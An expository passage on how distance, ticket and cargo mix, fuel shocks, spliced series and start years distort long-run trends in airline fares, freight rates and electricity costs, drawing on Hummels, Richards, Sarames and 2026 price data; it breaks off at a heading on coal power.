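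When only overall averages are available, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the cost per mile by the square root of the average flight length divided by a standard length. The rule implies that doubling the length of a flight cuts its cost per mile by 29%. The cost formula above gives a similar fall of 28% between 500 and 1,000 miles, but a fall of only 19% between 1,000 and 2,000 miles, so the rule adjusts too much over that range. An airline that moved from 1,000-mile to 2,000-mile flights would appear to have become 14% more expensive, even though its costs followed the same formula throughout.

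Some shifts between fares save passengers money. On routes of 1,001 to 1,500 miles, Southwest charged an average of $144 where it was the largest carrier, and American charged $211 where it was the largest. If travellers moved from American to Southwest, the formula would count the fall in yield as a mix effect, even though they would be paying less to travel about as far. Before discarding a mix effect, a forecaster should therefore check whether people have switched to a cheaper way of getting the same service or started buying a different one.

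Yield also depends on the route the plane takes. Suppose a passenger pays $180 to fly nonstop between cities 600 miles apart, or 30 cents a mile. If the airline replaces the nonstop flight with a 900-mile connection through a hub airport and charges the same fare, yield falls by a third to 20 cents a mile, even though the trip is slower and no cheaper. Dividing the fare by the direct distance between the cities avoids this distortion. Mayer, in *Federal Aviation Administration Methodology*, a late-1980s paper on airline forecasting, reports that the share of US trips on a single plane fell from 73% at the start of 1982 to about 65% at the end of 1987, as airlines built up their hubs.

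### Larger planes and fuller planes

Real yield on the main US airlines fell from about 19 cents in 1950 to about 11 cents in 1980, in 1980 dollars. These figures come from Sarames's *Aircraft Technology, Impact on Costs and Yields*, a paper from the aircraft maker Lockheed that also forecast fares. Yield fell by an average of 1.8% a year, but unevenly, by 12% in the 1950s, 27% in the 1960s, when jets took over, and 11% in the 1970s. Over the 30 years, the average plane grew from about 40 seats to 156, and its speed more than doubled.

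Lockheed's engineers estimated how much of this kind of saving came from better technology by comparing the Boeing 707 with the much larger 747. They calculated what a seat-mile (one seat flown one mile) would have cost on a plane the size of the 747 with the 707's technology. Size accounted for 78% of the saving and technology for 22%. The comparison covers only these two jets, so it does not show how much airlines gained by replacing propeller planes.

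The difference matters to a forecaster because airlines can use larger planes only where they have enough passengers to fill them. Larger planes were the main source of savings in Lockheed's comparison, but Richards reports that the average plane on US domestic flights shrank from a peak of 163 seats in 1983 to 142 by 2004.

Airlines did fill more of their seats. The load factor, the share of seat-miles that passengers occupy, connects an airline's costs to its cost per passenger:

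cost per passenger-mile = cost per seat-mile ÷ load factor

The load factor rose from 59.6% in 1983 to 74.4% in 2004. If the cost of a seat-mile had stayed the same, this would have cut the cost of a passenger-mile by 20%, or about 1% a year. Filling every remaining seat would cut it by only another 26% from its 2004 level.

Richards attributes most of the increase in load factor to smaller planes. If the number of passengers per plane had stayed at its 1983 level, the loss of 21 seats would have raised the load factor to 68.4%, so smaller planes account for about 60% of the gain. This part of the gain probably saved less money than one would infer from the load factor, because smaller planes tend to cost more per seat.

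Load factors cannot exceed 100%, but it is hard to know how close to that limit airlines can get. Sarames thought load factors could not go much above 63%, and airlines later exceeded that by more than ten percentage points.

### What deregulation did to fares

From 1938, a federal agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Mayer explains that fares depended mostly on distance, and that by the 1970s passengers on long flights were heavily subsidizing those on short ones. The Board began to allow more discounts in 1976, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. Within 18 months, the number of city pairs that airlines were allowed to serve rose from 24,000 to more than 106,000.

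The mix of tickets then changed quickly. According to industry figures that Mayer cites, discount tickets accounted for 48% of passenger-miles on major airlines in 1980 and cost an average of 43% less than the full fare. By 1987, their share was 91% and the average discount was 62%. These figures imply that the average passenger-mile cost 79% of the full fare in 1980 and 44% in 1987. Full fares rose sharply in the same years, so a record of full fares would show air travel getting much more expensive, even though most passengers were buying discount tickets.

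Even the direction of average fares is unclear in some accounts. Mayer writes both that real yield had increased since 1978 and that real fares fell in the early 1980s. Richards plots an industry series in which real yield declines almost continuously from the mid-to-late 1960s, with no obvious change at deregulation.

To estimate what deregulation saved passengers, economists have to work out what fares would have been without it. Many start from the Standard Industry Fare Level, a formula the government introduced as part of deregulation. It takes the regulated coach fare for each distance in 1979 and raises it in line with airlines' operating costs per seat-mile.

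Richards describes two prominent studies that used the formula. Morrison and Winston estimated in 1995 that passengers were saving $12 billion a year, in 1993 dollars. Borenstein and Rose estimated savings of $28 billion for 2005, with fares about 30% below what the formula gave.

Richards argues that both studies compared actual fares with a baseline that was too high. The formula gave the maximum coach fare, and the average passenger under regulation had paid about 15% less. Morrison and Winston also raised the formula fare by 8.7%, because they assumed that deregulation had raised airline productivity by 1.2% a year from 1976 to 1983. Richards attributes such gains mainly to larger planes, since the average number of seats per plane grew by 21% over those years.

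The choice of baseline alone can create or remove a large saving. Suppose the formula gives a fare of $100. Based on what passengers actually paid in 1979, Richards's baseline would be $86 and Morrison and Winston's would be about $109. An average fare of $86 would then show no saving against Richards's baseline but a 21% saving against Morrison and Winston's.

Richards compares average fares with the formula at each distance. The table gives the average fare as a share of the formula fare.

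| Trip length | 1979 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 miles | 98% | 140% | 133% |
| 501–750 miles | 97% | 106% | 95% |
| 1,001–1,500 miles | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| More than 2,000 miles | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| All trips | 86% | 90% | 73% |

Measured this way, fares were 4% higher in 2000 than they would have been under regulation, and 16% lower in 2005. Even on Richards's baseline, then, the 2005 saving was sizeable, about half of what Borenstein and Rose found. Passengers on the shortest routes were paying much more than in 1979, as one would expect, since regulation had kept short flights cheap at the expense of long ones.

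Most of the fall after 2000 came in the first two years, when demand collapsed after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Passengers shifted towards longer flights, which were cheaper relative to the formula, but this explains only a small part of the 21% drop between 2000 and 2002, because fares fell by at least 13% relative to the formula in every distance band. Airlines were also losing large amounts of money, so some of the saving came from selling tickets below cost, and Richards doubted that the saving would last.

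Richards's own baseline has a weakness in the other direction, because its formula uses airlines' actual costs after 1979. If competition forced airlines to cut costs, the formula fare fell too, and the comparison misses that part of the saving. Mayer reports that many new airlines had costs at least 50% below those of established ones. Richards replies that the industry as a whole showed no lasting jump in seat-miles per employee until 2002, and that labour's share of costs fell only from 38% in 1979 to 34% in 2000.

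The steady decline in real yield does not settle the question either. Jets and larger planes drove the decline before 1978, but those savings had largely run out by the mid-1980s. Without deregulation, the decline might have slowed. A trend can look unbroken because a new cause replaced the old one as it faded, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that another cause will appear in time.

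### The fuel shocks of the 1970s

US airlines paid about 12.5 cents for a gallon of jet fuel in 1973 and 86.5 cents in 1980, according to Sarames. Fuel rose from less than 13% of their operating costs to about 31%. Yet real yield was lower in 1980 than in 1975. Sarames's costs per seat-mile, in 1979 dollars, show how airlines absorbed the increase up to 1979.

| Cost per seat-mile | 1975 | 1979 | Yearly change |
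|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 1.13 cents | 1.53 cents | 8.0% rise |
| Everything else | 5.06 cents | 4.53 cents | 2.7% fall |
| Total | 6.18 cents | 6.06 cents | 0.5% fall |

Airlines were cutting their non-fuel costs quickly, and they used 11% less fuel per seat-mile, which limited the rise in their fuel bill. A forecaster with only the total cost would conclude that air travel had almost stopped improving. The US airlines' trade association, A4A, cautions in its *Passenger Airline Cost Index (PACI)* (2026) that cost per seat-mile can mask the true cost of an input because it also reflects productivity. Tracking the price of fuel separately from the amount used avoids this problem.

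Projecting the 2.7% fall forward would also have been a mistake. Between 1975 and 1979, airlines raised the average number of seats per plane from 137 to 150 and flew each plane almost an hour and a half longer each day. Sarames describes denser seating, fuller planes and longer flying days as gains an airline can usually make only once.

Regulation delayed the effect of fuel prices on yield. Real fuel prices almost doubled in 1979, and Mayer reports that the Board was too slow to raise the limit on coach fares, so for a time fares lagged and yield understated the cost of flying. Fuel costs had returned to roughly their earlier level by 1983, so in a series that started at the peak, this fall would look like progress.

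### The rise in fares in 2026

The 12-month increase in US air fares grew from 7.1% in February 2026 to 14.9% in March, 20.7% in April and 26.7% in May, and was 26.5% in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). Fares were still up 22.4% in the year to September, according to Airways' *U.S. Airline Fares Jump 22.4% Year Over Year* (2026). There is no 12-month figure for October because a government shutdown had interrupted data collection a year earlier (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026).

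The main cause was the war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked in late February, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz (AirlineGeeks, *Air Fares Up Nearly 27% Over Last Year*, 2026). By early April, jet fuel had reached $4.88 a gallon, more than twice its 2025 average. If fuel made up a quarter of an airline's costs, doubling its price would raise total costs by 25%, so the fuel shock could plausibly cause a fare increase of this size. Major airlines said that higher passenger revenue at first covered only part of their extra fuel costs (Yamat, *High airfares could stick around even if jet fuel prices fall*, 2026).

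Fuel does not explain the whole increase. Fares fell 5.4% in the year to November 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Airline fares decreased 5.4 percent over the year ending November 2025*, 2025), but in February, when the war had barely begun, they were 7.1% higher than a year earlier. If fares would have stayed 7.1% above the previous year's without the war, the war and what followed account for a further rise of about 18%.

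The fuel shock started the increase in fares, but they stayed high when fuel became cheaper for a while. NPR's *The price of jet fuel is falling* (2026) reported that jet fuel was down to $2.80 a gallon in mid-June. The price reached a low of $2.70 that month, then climbed back to $4.53 by mid-September. Yamat cites the economist Brett House, who explains that airlines set their schedules months in advance and have good reason to be cautious about cutting fares when fuel prices swing so widely. *Those Higher Airfares May Stick Even if Fuel Prices Drop* (Maharishi, 2026) adds that strong demand and fewer competitors let airlines keep fares up.

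Consumer prices in general rose 4.2% in the year to May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Summary* (2026), so fares rose about 22% in real terms. That would undo more than ten years of improvement at the 1950–1980 rate. If a forecaster calculated the annual improvement rate from the first and last values of a 20-year series, an increase of this size in the final year would lower that rate by about one percentage point. Such jumps are not very rare, and US Inflation Calculator's *airfare inflation* records a rise of 26.5% in the year to February 2023.

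### A long-run chart made from two series

Many accounts of globalization reproduce a chart that shows transport and communication getting steadily cheaper since 1930. In one version, Our World in Data's *The decline of transport and communication costs relative to 1930*, the line for air travel joins two measures, according to its note. Up to 2000 it shows average airline revenue per passenger-mile. After that it shows an index of US import air passenger fares, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import air passenger fares rose 9.3 percent* (2021) defines as what US residents pay foreign airlines for international travel.

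A statistician splices two series like these by rescaling the later one so that the lines meet in the year of the join. This removes the visible gap but not the difference in what the numbers measure. Yield falls when passengers shift to longer flights or cheaper types of ticket. A price index aims to compare like with like, so it leaves out most of that effect. The later series also excludes domestic flights.

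To see how this affects a fitted rate in the invented example, suppose a statistician uses yield up to year 20 and an index of unchanged fares from then on.

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield throughout | 18 cents | 14 cents | 10 cents | 1.5% |
| Index of fares throughout | 14 cents | 14 cents | 14 cents | 0% |
| Yield joined to the index | 18 cents | 14 cents | 14 cents | 0.6% |

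The joined series gives a rate of 0.6% a year, which is wrong for both yield and fares. It also makes progress appear to stop in year 20, although only the measure changed then. The join in the real data could bias the rate in either direction, because fares on foreign airlines' international flights may have risen faster or more slowly than other fares.

Average fares on US domestic flights fell sharply just after 2000, at least relative to airlines' costs. Another long-run chart, the Geography of Transport Systems' *Transport and Communication Costs Indexes, 1920-2025*, states that air fares had levelled off by around 2000 and have not changed significantly since, and attributes this to the heavy investment that air travel requires. But its data are full economy fares, and passengers on the major US airlines were already flying only 9% of their miles at full fare in 1987.

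A forecaster who has to use a spliced series should fit a separate rate to each part and compare the two measures in years when both exist. The consumer index for air fares rose by 22.4% in the year to September 2026. Import air fares rose by 11.8% over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import air passenger fares increased 11.8 percent* (2026), so the joined chart shows only about half the increase that US consumers faced in the latest fuel shock.

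## Freight rates: distance, cargo, fuel prices and the starting year

Economists often measure the price of freight as revenue per ton-kilometre (one ton carried one kilometre). Like yield, this measure falls when trips get longer. It also depends on the cargo and the price of fuel. Official US records of freight costs begin in 1974, during an oil shock.

The economist David Hummels (2007) compared many of these records in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* and found that air freight had become about ten times cheaper since the 1950s. Ocean freight cost not much less than it had then relative to the value of the goods, because increases in other costs had offset most of the gains from technology.

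### Air cargo after the jet engine

Airlines worldwide earned $3.87 per ton-kilometre of cargo in 1955 and less than $0.30 in 2004, in 2000 dollars. These figures come from *Globalisation and Freight Transport Costs in Maritime Shipping and Aviation* (Hummels 2009), a follow-up that restates many of the 2007 results. Revenue per ton-kilometre fell by 8.1% a year from 1955 to 1972 and by 3.5% a year from 1972 to 2003.

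At those rates, it was about 92 cents in 1972 and 31 cents in 2003. A forecaster in 1972 who extended the 8.1% decline would have predicted 7 cents for 2003, less than a quarter of the actual figure. With 17 past yearly changes and an assumed volatility of 0.10, the random-walk formula would have given a 90% range of 1.4 to 31 cents for 2003, with the actual figure at the very top.

The fast decline coincided with the switch from propeller planes to jets, which airlines could make only once. The fall in Gordon's quality-adjusted aircraft prices slowed at the same time, from at least 12.8% a year before 1972 to at most 3.8% a year afterwards. A forecaster who knew that jets were widespread by 1972 had good reason to expect slower progress.

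Prices on individual routes fell much less than average revenue did. From 1973 to 1993, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, surveyed cargo rates between thousands of pairs of cities. Hummels used the results to estimate the real price of sending a kilogram a typical distance. This price rose by 2.87% a year from 1973 to 1980, largely because of oil prices, and then fell by 2.52% a year until 1993. Over the 20 years, it fell by only about 13%, or 0.7% a year, whereas a fall of 3.5% a year would have halved it.

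The exact rate is also uncertain in the survey data. An earlier paper, *Have International Transportation Costs Declined?* (Hummels 1999), used the same survey and found a fall of 1.53% a year, with most of the decline before 1980. That timing conflicted with the revenue figures, which Hummels was inclined to discount as crude. In the later version, most of the decline comes after 1980, which matches the revenue figures. Both versions support a slow decline over the 20 years, but their estimated rates differ by a factor of two.

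### Longer hauls

The average air shipment travelled 2,600 miles in 1975 and 3,383 miles in 2004, according to Hummels. To find out how much this lowered revenue per ton-kilometre, a forecaster needs the distance elasticity, the percentage by which the charge for a shipment rises when the distance rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, the charge per ton-kilometre changes in proportion to

distance^(e − 1)

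If the elasticity were 1, the charge would rise in proportion to distance, and longer hauls would not change the average. In US import data, Hummels estimated an elasticity of 0.43 for 1974 and 0.16 for 2004. The worldwide survey gave 0.81 for 1973. The table shows what each elasticity implies for the 30% increase in distance.

| Distance elasticity | Fall in revenue per ton-kilometre, 1975–2004 | Yearly fall |
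|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (world, 1973) | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.43 (US imports, 1974) | 14% | 0.5% |
| 0.16 (US imports, 2004) | 20% | 0.8% |

Longer hauls therefore explain less than a quarter of the 3.5% yearly decline and cannot account for most of the gap between average revenue and the survey prices. Some of that gap may come from the two series covering different years, and some from faster growth on cheap routes than on expensive ones.

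The fall in the elasticity from 0.43 to 0.16 was a change in prices, separate from the change in average distance. In 1974, flying goods to the United States from 14,000 kilometres away cost 2.3 times as much as flying them from 2,000 kilometres away. By 2004, it cost about 1.4 times as much. Long routes had become cheaper relative to short ones, so a single worldwide rate would be too low for long routes and too high for short ones.

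### Changes in the cargo

Trade economists usually express freight as a percentage of the value of the goods, which they call the ad valorem cost. This percentage is easy to compare with a tariff, but it depends on what people buy. In an example from Hummels, shipping a bottle of wine from France by sea costs $4, which is 25% of the price of a $16 bottle and 2.5% of the price of a $160 bottle. If importers switch to the more expensive wine, the percentage falls even though shipping a bottle still costs $4.

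To remove such effects, Hummels used detailed records of US imports from 1974 to 2004, which list the weight, value and freight charge for each type of product from each country. The regression had this form:

log(freight ÷ value) = product-and-country level + β × log(weight ÷ value) + year effect

The first term gives each product-country pair its own constant, so a shift in trade from Brazilian iron ore to Taiwanese shoes does not look like a fall in freight costs. The second term allows for changes within a pair, such as Taiwan exporting more expensive shoes. The year effects then show how freight costs changed for similar goods from the same country.

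For air freight, β was about 0.49. Shoes worth $100 a kilogram would have an ad valorem cost about a third as high as that of shoes worth $10 a kilogram. The charge per kilogram would still be about three times as high, partly because valuable goods need more insurance and more careful handling, and partly because carriers can charge more to move them.

Spending on air freight as a share of the value of air imports fell by only two percentage points in 30 years, but the adjusted cost fell further. One likely reason is that cheaper flights attracted heavier goods, which raised the average share spent on freight.

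Ocean freight also shows more improvement with the adjustment, but only in the later years. The unadjusted share fell quickly at first, then fluctuated for 25 years. The adjusted cost fell at first, rose until the mid-1980s, then declined for two decades. A forecaster using the unadjusted series would have missed that decline.

Total freight spending can rise while every freight rate falls. Suppose sea freight costs 5% of the value of goods and air freight 12%, and both rates fall by a tenth. If the share of goods going by air rises from 10% to 35%, average spending rises from 5.7% to 6.7% of value. The importers are paying for faster delivery, a benefit the average does not measure.

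### Dollars per ton or share of the price

Whether bulk shipping rates show an improvement can depend on the price index used to deflate them. Owners of bulk carriers hire them out by the voyage to move goods such as iron ore, coal and grain, at a rate in dollars per ton. Hummels divided an index of these rates by two price indexes. The rate had fallen to half its 1960 level and a third of its 1952 level when divided by the US GDP deflator, which covers prices across the economy. It swung widely but showed no downward trend when divided by the prices of the commodities shipped.

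Both results can be true because the commodities also became cheaper. If wheat costs $100 a ton and shipping it costs $20, and both prices halve in real terms, freight costs half as much per ton but is still 20% of the price of the wheat. A company that has to move a million tons a year needs the price per ton. An economist needs the percentage to study whether freight discourages trade, but it doesn't measure progress in shipping alone because it also depends on progress in farming and mining.

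The real freight rate per ton fell by about a third between 1952 and 1960, or almost 5% a year, so a series that starts in 1952 shows much faster progress than one that starts in 1960.

Other records of bulk shipping show less improvement. In Hummels's 1999 paper, real rates for hiring a whole ship for a fixed period rose between 1960 and 1980 and were back at their 1960 level in 1989. Voyage rates also leave out most port charges, because cargo owners usually pay those separately. At Rotterdam, port charges for bulk goods more than doubled between 1965 and 1976.

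Bulk rates also depend on how many ships are available when customers need them. Jacks and Stuermer (2021), in *Dry bulk shipping and the evolution of maritime transport costs, 1850–2020*, found that real rates fell by 79% over 170 years, an average of 0.9% a year, with long rises and falls. Changes in demand for shipping affected rates far more than changes in fuel prices or in the supply of ships. A forecaster whose data start during a trade boom will therefore overestimate the rate of improvement, even if fuel was cheap at the time.

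Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, estimated a broader measure covering all transport by dividing total transport spending in 24 countries by the amount of transport that trade required. Between 1970 and 2014, the cost of moving a ton one kilometre fell by 33–39%, or about 1% a year. The cost of moving a dollar's worth of goods one kilometre fell by 48–62%, or 1.5–2.2% a year. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much of the spending was on domestic transport.

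In Ganapati and Wong's data, the freight cost per dollar of goods fell faster than the cost per ton, while in Hummels's bulk series it fell more slowly. The main reason is that Ganapati and Wong value all goods at constant prices, so falling commodity prices do not make freight look more expensive. They also include manufactured goods, which are worth far more per ton than grain or ore.

The cost per ton-kilometre is an average over routes and goods whose shares of trade have changed. Between 1965 and 2020, transport by weight grew by 45% relative to the world economy on routes under 5,000 kilometres, and more than doubled on longer ones. Since 2000, raw materials have accounted for all of the growth relative to the economy. Long hauls of bulk goods are cheap per ton-kilometre, so the shift towards them probably explains some of the 1% annual decline in average cost.

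### Why containers barely show in average rates

Container ships entered international service in 1966, and early studies predicted savings of 50–60% compared with conventional cargo ships. The predictions were reasonable because a conventional ship spent half to two-thirds of its life in port, being loaded and unloaded by hand. Hummels cites a United Nations estimate that containers could cut port time by up to 60%. A 60% cut would let a ship that had spent 60% of its time in port make about 56% more voyages a year.

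A German index of rates for liners, the scheduled ships that carry most manufactured goods, shows no such saving in the 1970s. Relative to general prices in Germany, rates fell until the early 1970s, rose steeply from 1974 and began a lasting decline only after 1985. Part of the peak in 1983–1985 came from a fall in the value of the German mark, which made all foreign services more expensive for Germans, rather than from changes in shipping.

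Other costs were rising as containers spread. The cost of building a container ship rose by more than 300% between 1971 and 1977, compared with 161% for a conventional liner, and port costs rose by 10–40% a year. Shipping companies had also built fast container ships that used two or three times as much fuel for their capacity as conventional ones. They made sense when fuel was cheap but became very expensive to run after 1973.

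The official US statistics begin too late to cover the arrival of containers, so Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, relied on little-used government surveys of US imports. Freight costs fell from 10% of the value of imports in 1965 to 6.7% in 1973, but most of the decline came in the first year, before containers had spread. Between 1967 and 1973, the share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Some of the smallest reductions were for the goods that were easiest to put in containers.

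Bridgman's explanation is that dockworkers captured much of the saving. In the port of New York and New Jersey, cargo handled per hour of labour rose by 136% between 1966 and 1975. In a fully competitive market, that would have cut the labour cost per ton by about 58%, but the real cost fell by only 14%. Wages per ton fell by 45%, but the dockworkers' union had negotiated compensation for lost work, including pay for at least 1,400 hours a year, and these benefits offset most of the saving.

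Labour costs began to fall faster in the late 1970s, as the cost of these compensation agreements shrank. A forecaster in 1973 could have concluded from freight rates that containers did not save money, even though the technology was already working. A forecaster in the late 1980s could have made the opposite mistake by treating the savings from the end of the payments as continuing technical progress.

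Shipping companies could keep some of the savings as well. Liner companies on many routes belonged to cartels that set prices. Even in 2006, one in six pairs of trading countries had only one liner service, and more than half had three or fewer. In a model Hummels describes, the markup halves when a second company enters a route. Such competition lowers freight rates without any change in ships or ports.

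Regressions can detect an effect of containers that the average rates hide, because they compare the same product from the same country before and after it moved into containers. Hummels's 2009 paper reports that doubling the share of cargo in containers reduces shipping costs by 13.4%. That figure appears to be a regression coefficient of 0.134. If the regression uses logarithms, doubling the share would multiply the cost by 2^(−0.134), a fall of about 9%. Hummels also cites a study by Blonigen and Wilson, which used data from 1990 to 2004 and found a fall of 5% for each doubling of the share.

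If the share of a country's cargo carried in containers rose from 10% to 80%, which is three doublings, the corrected coefficient implies a total saving of 24%. Blonigen and Wilson's estimate implies 14%. Both are far below the early predictions of 50–60%, but they cover only part of the benefit. Shippers can also move a container from truck to train to ship without unpacking it, and most freight data omit the journey to and from the port. Inland transport made up 28–60% of the total bill in the data Hummels reports for seven Asian exporters.

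### Starting in 1974

Excluding trade with Canada and Mexico, US spending on freight fell from about 8% of import value in 1974 to about 4% in 1997, an average decline of 3% a year. New Zealand's longer record, from 1963 to 1997, shows no clear trend. Freight spending there was lowest in 1970, at 7% of import value, and highest in 1974, at 11%.

Comparing the first and last values in the New Zealand data gives a decline if the series begins in 1974 and an increase if it begins in 1970. Hummels argues that much of the apparent US decline also comes from starting in 1974, when the oil shock had pushed up freight costs.

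To estimate the size of the effect, Hummels used the fuel elasticity, the percentage by which freight costs rise when the price of fuel rises by 1%. The estimates for ocean freight ranged from about 0.23 to 0.32. The real price of ship fuel rose fourfold between 1973 and 1974, and Hummels concluded, using an elasticity of 0.232, that this had raised ocean freight costs by 92%. The same figure appears in an early draft of the study and in the 2009 paper.

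The calculation seems to multiply 0.232 by four. But an elasticity from a regression on logarithms works as an exponent:

4^0.232 = 1.38

The increase is therefore 38%. Even the highest estimate, 0.32, gives only 56%.

The correction changes how much long-run progress the 1974 figure implies. Hummels's adjusted ocean freight cost was 9.9% of the value of the goods in 1974. Dividing that by 1.92 gives about 5.2% for 1973, which Hummels describes as comparable to the level in 2000, so by this calculation the cost did not fall over those 27 years. The table repeats the calculation with the smaller increases, taking the cost in 2000 as 5.2%.

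| Assumed effect of the fuel shock | Implied cost in 1973 | Average yearly fall, 1973–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (Hummels) | 5.2% | 0% |
| 56% (elasticity of 0.32) | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| 38% (elasticity of 0.232) | 7.2% | 1.2% |

Starting in 1974 and ignoring the fuel shock gives a fall of 2.4% a year, which Hummels was right to consider too high. But with the corrected arithmetic, the fuel shock accounts for about half of the decline since 1974 instead of all of it, and ocean freight did become cheaper relative to the goods it carried.

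Hummels supports the 92% figure by comparing it with a study of North Atlantic shipping companies by Sletmo and Williams, in which costs rose by as much as 86%. But that increase applies only to the cost of operating the ships. *Energy Prices and the Expansion of World Trade* (Bridgman 2003) reports that fuel costs in the study rose from 0.4 times other operating costs in 1972 to 1.6 times in 1974. If other operating costs stayed the same, the total rose from 1.4 to 2.6, which gives the 86% increase. Liner companies also had to pay for ships, containers and cargo handling, so their total costs rose by much less. If operating costs made up 40% of the total, for example, the increase would have been about 34%.

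Bridgman's 1965–1973 data include the year before the shock, when freight cost 6.7% of the value of all US imports. Hummels's 1999 paper gives 6.4% for 1974. The two figures come from different sources, but they suggest that the overall US share did not start from an unusual peak in 1974, before falling to about 4.3% by 1988. Freight rates may still have risen sharply in 1974 without raising the share, because the price of imported oil also soared, which increased the total value of imports.

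### Separating fuel from other costs

A fuel elasticity also lets a forecaster estimate how much of a past decline came from cheaper fuel. If the real price of fuel halves over 20 years and the elasticity is 0.232, freight costs fall by 15%, or 0.8% a year, without any improvement in the ships. A forecaster can subtract that 0.8% from the measured annual rate of decline and make a separate assumption about future fuel prices.

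The elasticity of freight rates with respect to fuel prices depends on the type of transport. Bridgman cites an estimate of about 0.4 for ships carrying coal and grain between the United States and Europe. At that elasticity, a fourfold rise in fuel prices would raise freight rates by 74%. Liners spend more on cargo handling and containers, so fuel is a smaller share of their costs.

Even for liners, the relationship between oil prices and freight rates has varied widely in recent periods. Oil prices doubled between early 2002 and late 2004, and liner rates rose by an average of 25%. Oil prices doubled again by early 2008, but liner rates rose by only 11%. In logarithms, these increases imply elasticities of 0.32 and 0.15. Neither figure isolates the effect of fuel prices, because demand was also changing. In the first period, rates from Asia to Europe rose by as much as 71%, while rates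 on routes out of the United States fell.

Hummels compared airlines' total operating costs with fuel prices between early 2002 and early 2008. Costs roughly doubled while fuel prices rose about 4.5-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.48 if the whole increase in costs is attributed to fuel. But fuel's share of operating costs rose from 9.9% to 29.4%, so fuel accounted for about half of the increase. Counting only that half gives an elasticity of about 0.27, close to the 0.26 that Hummels estimated for air cargo from the import data.

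### Air freight prices since 2000

Air freight stopped getting cheaper soon after 2000. Hummels reports that rates rose by about a third between 2000 and 2008 and attributes this to higher oil prices and the cost of extra security after the attacks of September 2001. The US government's price index for air freight into the country, set at 100 for 2000, was 194.3 in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Inbound Price Index (International Services)* (2026). It rose by an average of 2.6% a year, about the same as US consumer prices, so air freight cost roughly as much in real terms as in 2000.

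Starting a trend in the pandemic can mislead forecasters, as starting one in 1974 did. YCharts' *US Services Inbound Index*, which republishes the government figures, lists the index at 296.2 in January 2022.

| Start of the series | Index at the start | Average yearly change to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 2.6% rise |
| January 2022 | 296.2 | 9.4% fall |
| February 2023 | 180.4 | 2.4% rise |

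These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but no reasonable adjustment would make the three rates similar. The rapid fall after January 2022 reflects the end of a shortage.

The 2026 fuel shock has so far had a modest effect on this index, which rose 7% between February and April. With an elasticity of 0.26, the doubling of fuel prices would eventually raise air freight prices by about 20%. Some of the increase may come after April, since many customers pay rates agreed in advance.

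Prices also depend on which way the cargo is going. In the year to February 2026, the price of air freight into the United States rose by 6.8%, while the price of outbound air freight fell by 5.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 10 U.S. International Price Indexes for Selected Transportation Services* (2026). Prices for freight from Europe rose by 20.7%, and prices for freight to Asia fell by 11.7%. Changes in aircraft technology cannot explain these differences, because airlines use the same planes in both directions. At sea, Hummels found that shipping a container from Asia to the United States cost twice as much as shipping one back, probably because far more goods crossed the Pacific eastward than westward.

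## Electricity: parts of a cost that fall at different rates

The cost of electricity has several parts that can change separately, as fuel can within a freight rate, including fuel, equipment, construction work and interest. Researchers have long records for many of these parts, so a forecaster can project each one and add up the results.

### Why the total slows down

Suppose a service costs $100. Half pays for a part that gets 10% cheaper every year, and half pays for a part whose cost never changes.

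| Year | Falling part | Flat part | Total | Trend of the first ten years, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0 | $50.0 | $100.0 | $100.0 |
| 10 | $17.4 | $50.0 | $67.4 | $67.4 |
| 20 | $6.1 | $50.0 | $56.1 | $45.5 |
| 30 | $2.1 | $50.0 | $52.1 | $30.7 |

Over the first ten years, the total falls by an average of 3.9% a year. A forecaster who extends that rate predicts a cost of $31 in year 30, but the true cost is $52. From year 18 on, the predicted total is lower than the cost of the flat part alone.

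In any year, the total falls at the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their shares of the total:

rate for the total = Σ (share of part × rate for part)

At the start, this gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0%, or 5%. By year 10, the falling part is only 26% of the total, so the rate has dropped to 2.6%, and by year 30 it is 0.4%. As long as each part's rate stays constant, the fastest-falling part makes up a shrinking share of the total, so the total's decline slows. The total follows an exponential trend only if all the parts fall at the same rate.

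### The levelized cost formula

The levelized cost of electricity is the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life, including financing. For a solar or wind farm, which burns no fuel, Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate it as:

levelized cost = (investment × capital recovery factor + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

Investment, running cost and output all refer to one kilowatt of capacity. The investment has two parts. One is the main piece of equipment, a solar module or a wind turbine. The other is the balance of system, which covers installation, wiring, permits and everything else the owner needs before the farm can operate. The capital recovery factor turns the investment into equal yearly payments that repay it with interest. If r is the yearly rate that lenders and shareholders require and n is the plant's life in years:

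capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Suppose a solar farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt, of which $400 is for modules and $600 for the balance of system. It lasts 30 years and investors require a 5% annual return, so the capital recovery factor is 6.5% and the yearly payment is $65 per kilowatt. Running costs are 1% of the investment, or another $10 per kilowatt each year. If each kilowatt produces 1.5 megawatt-hours a year, the electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

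| Change to the solar farm | Levelized cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| Modules cost half as much | $40 |
| Investors require 10% instead of 5% | $77 |
| A cloudier site produces 1.0 megawatt-hours a year | $75 |

If the required return fell from 10% to 5% over 20 years, the cost of electricity would fall by 2.2% a year without any change in the technology. A levelized cost also leaves out storage and other costs of supplying power when there is no sun or wind.

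### Coal power and a fuel price without a trend

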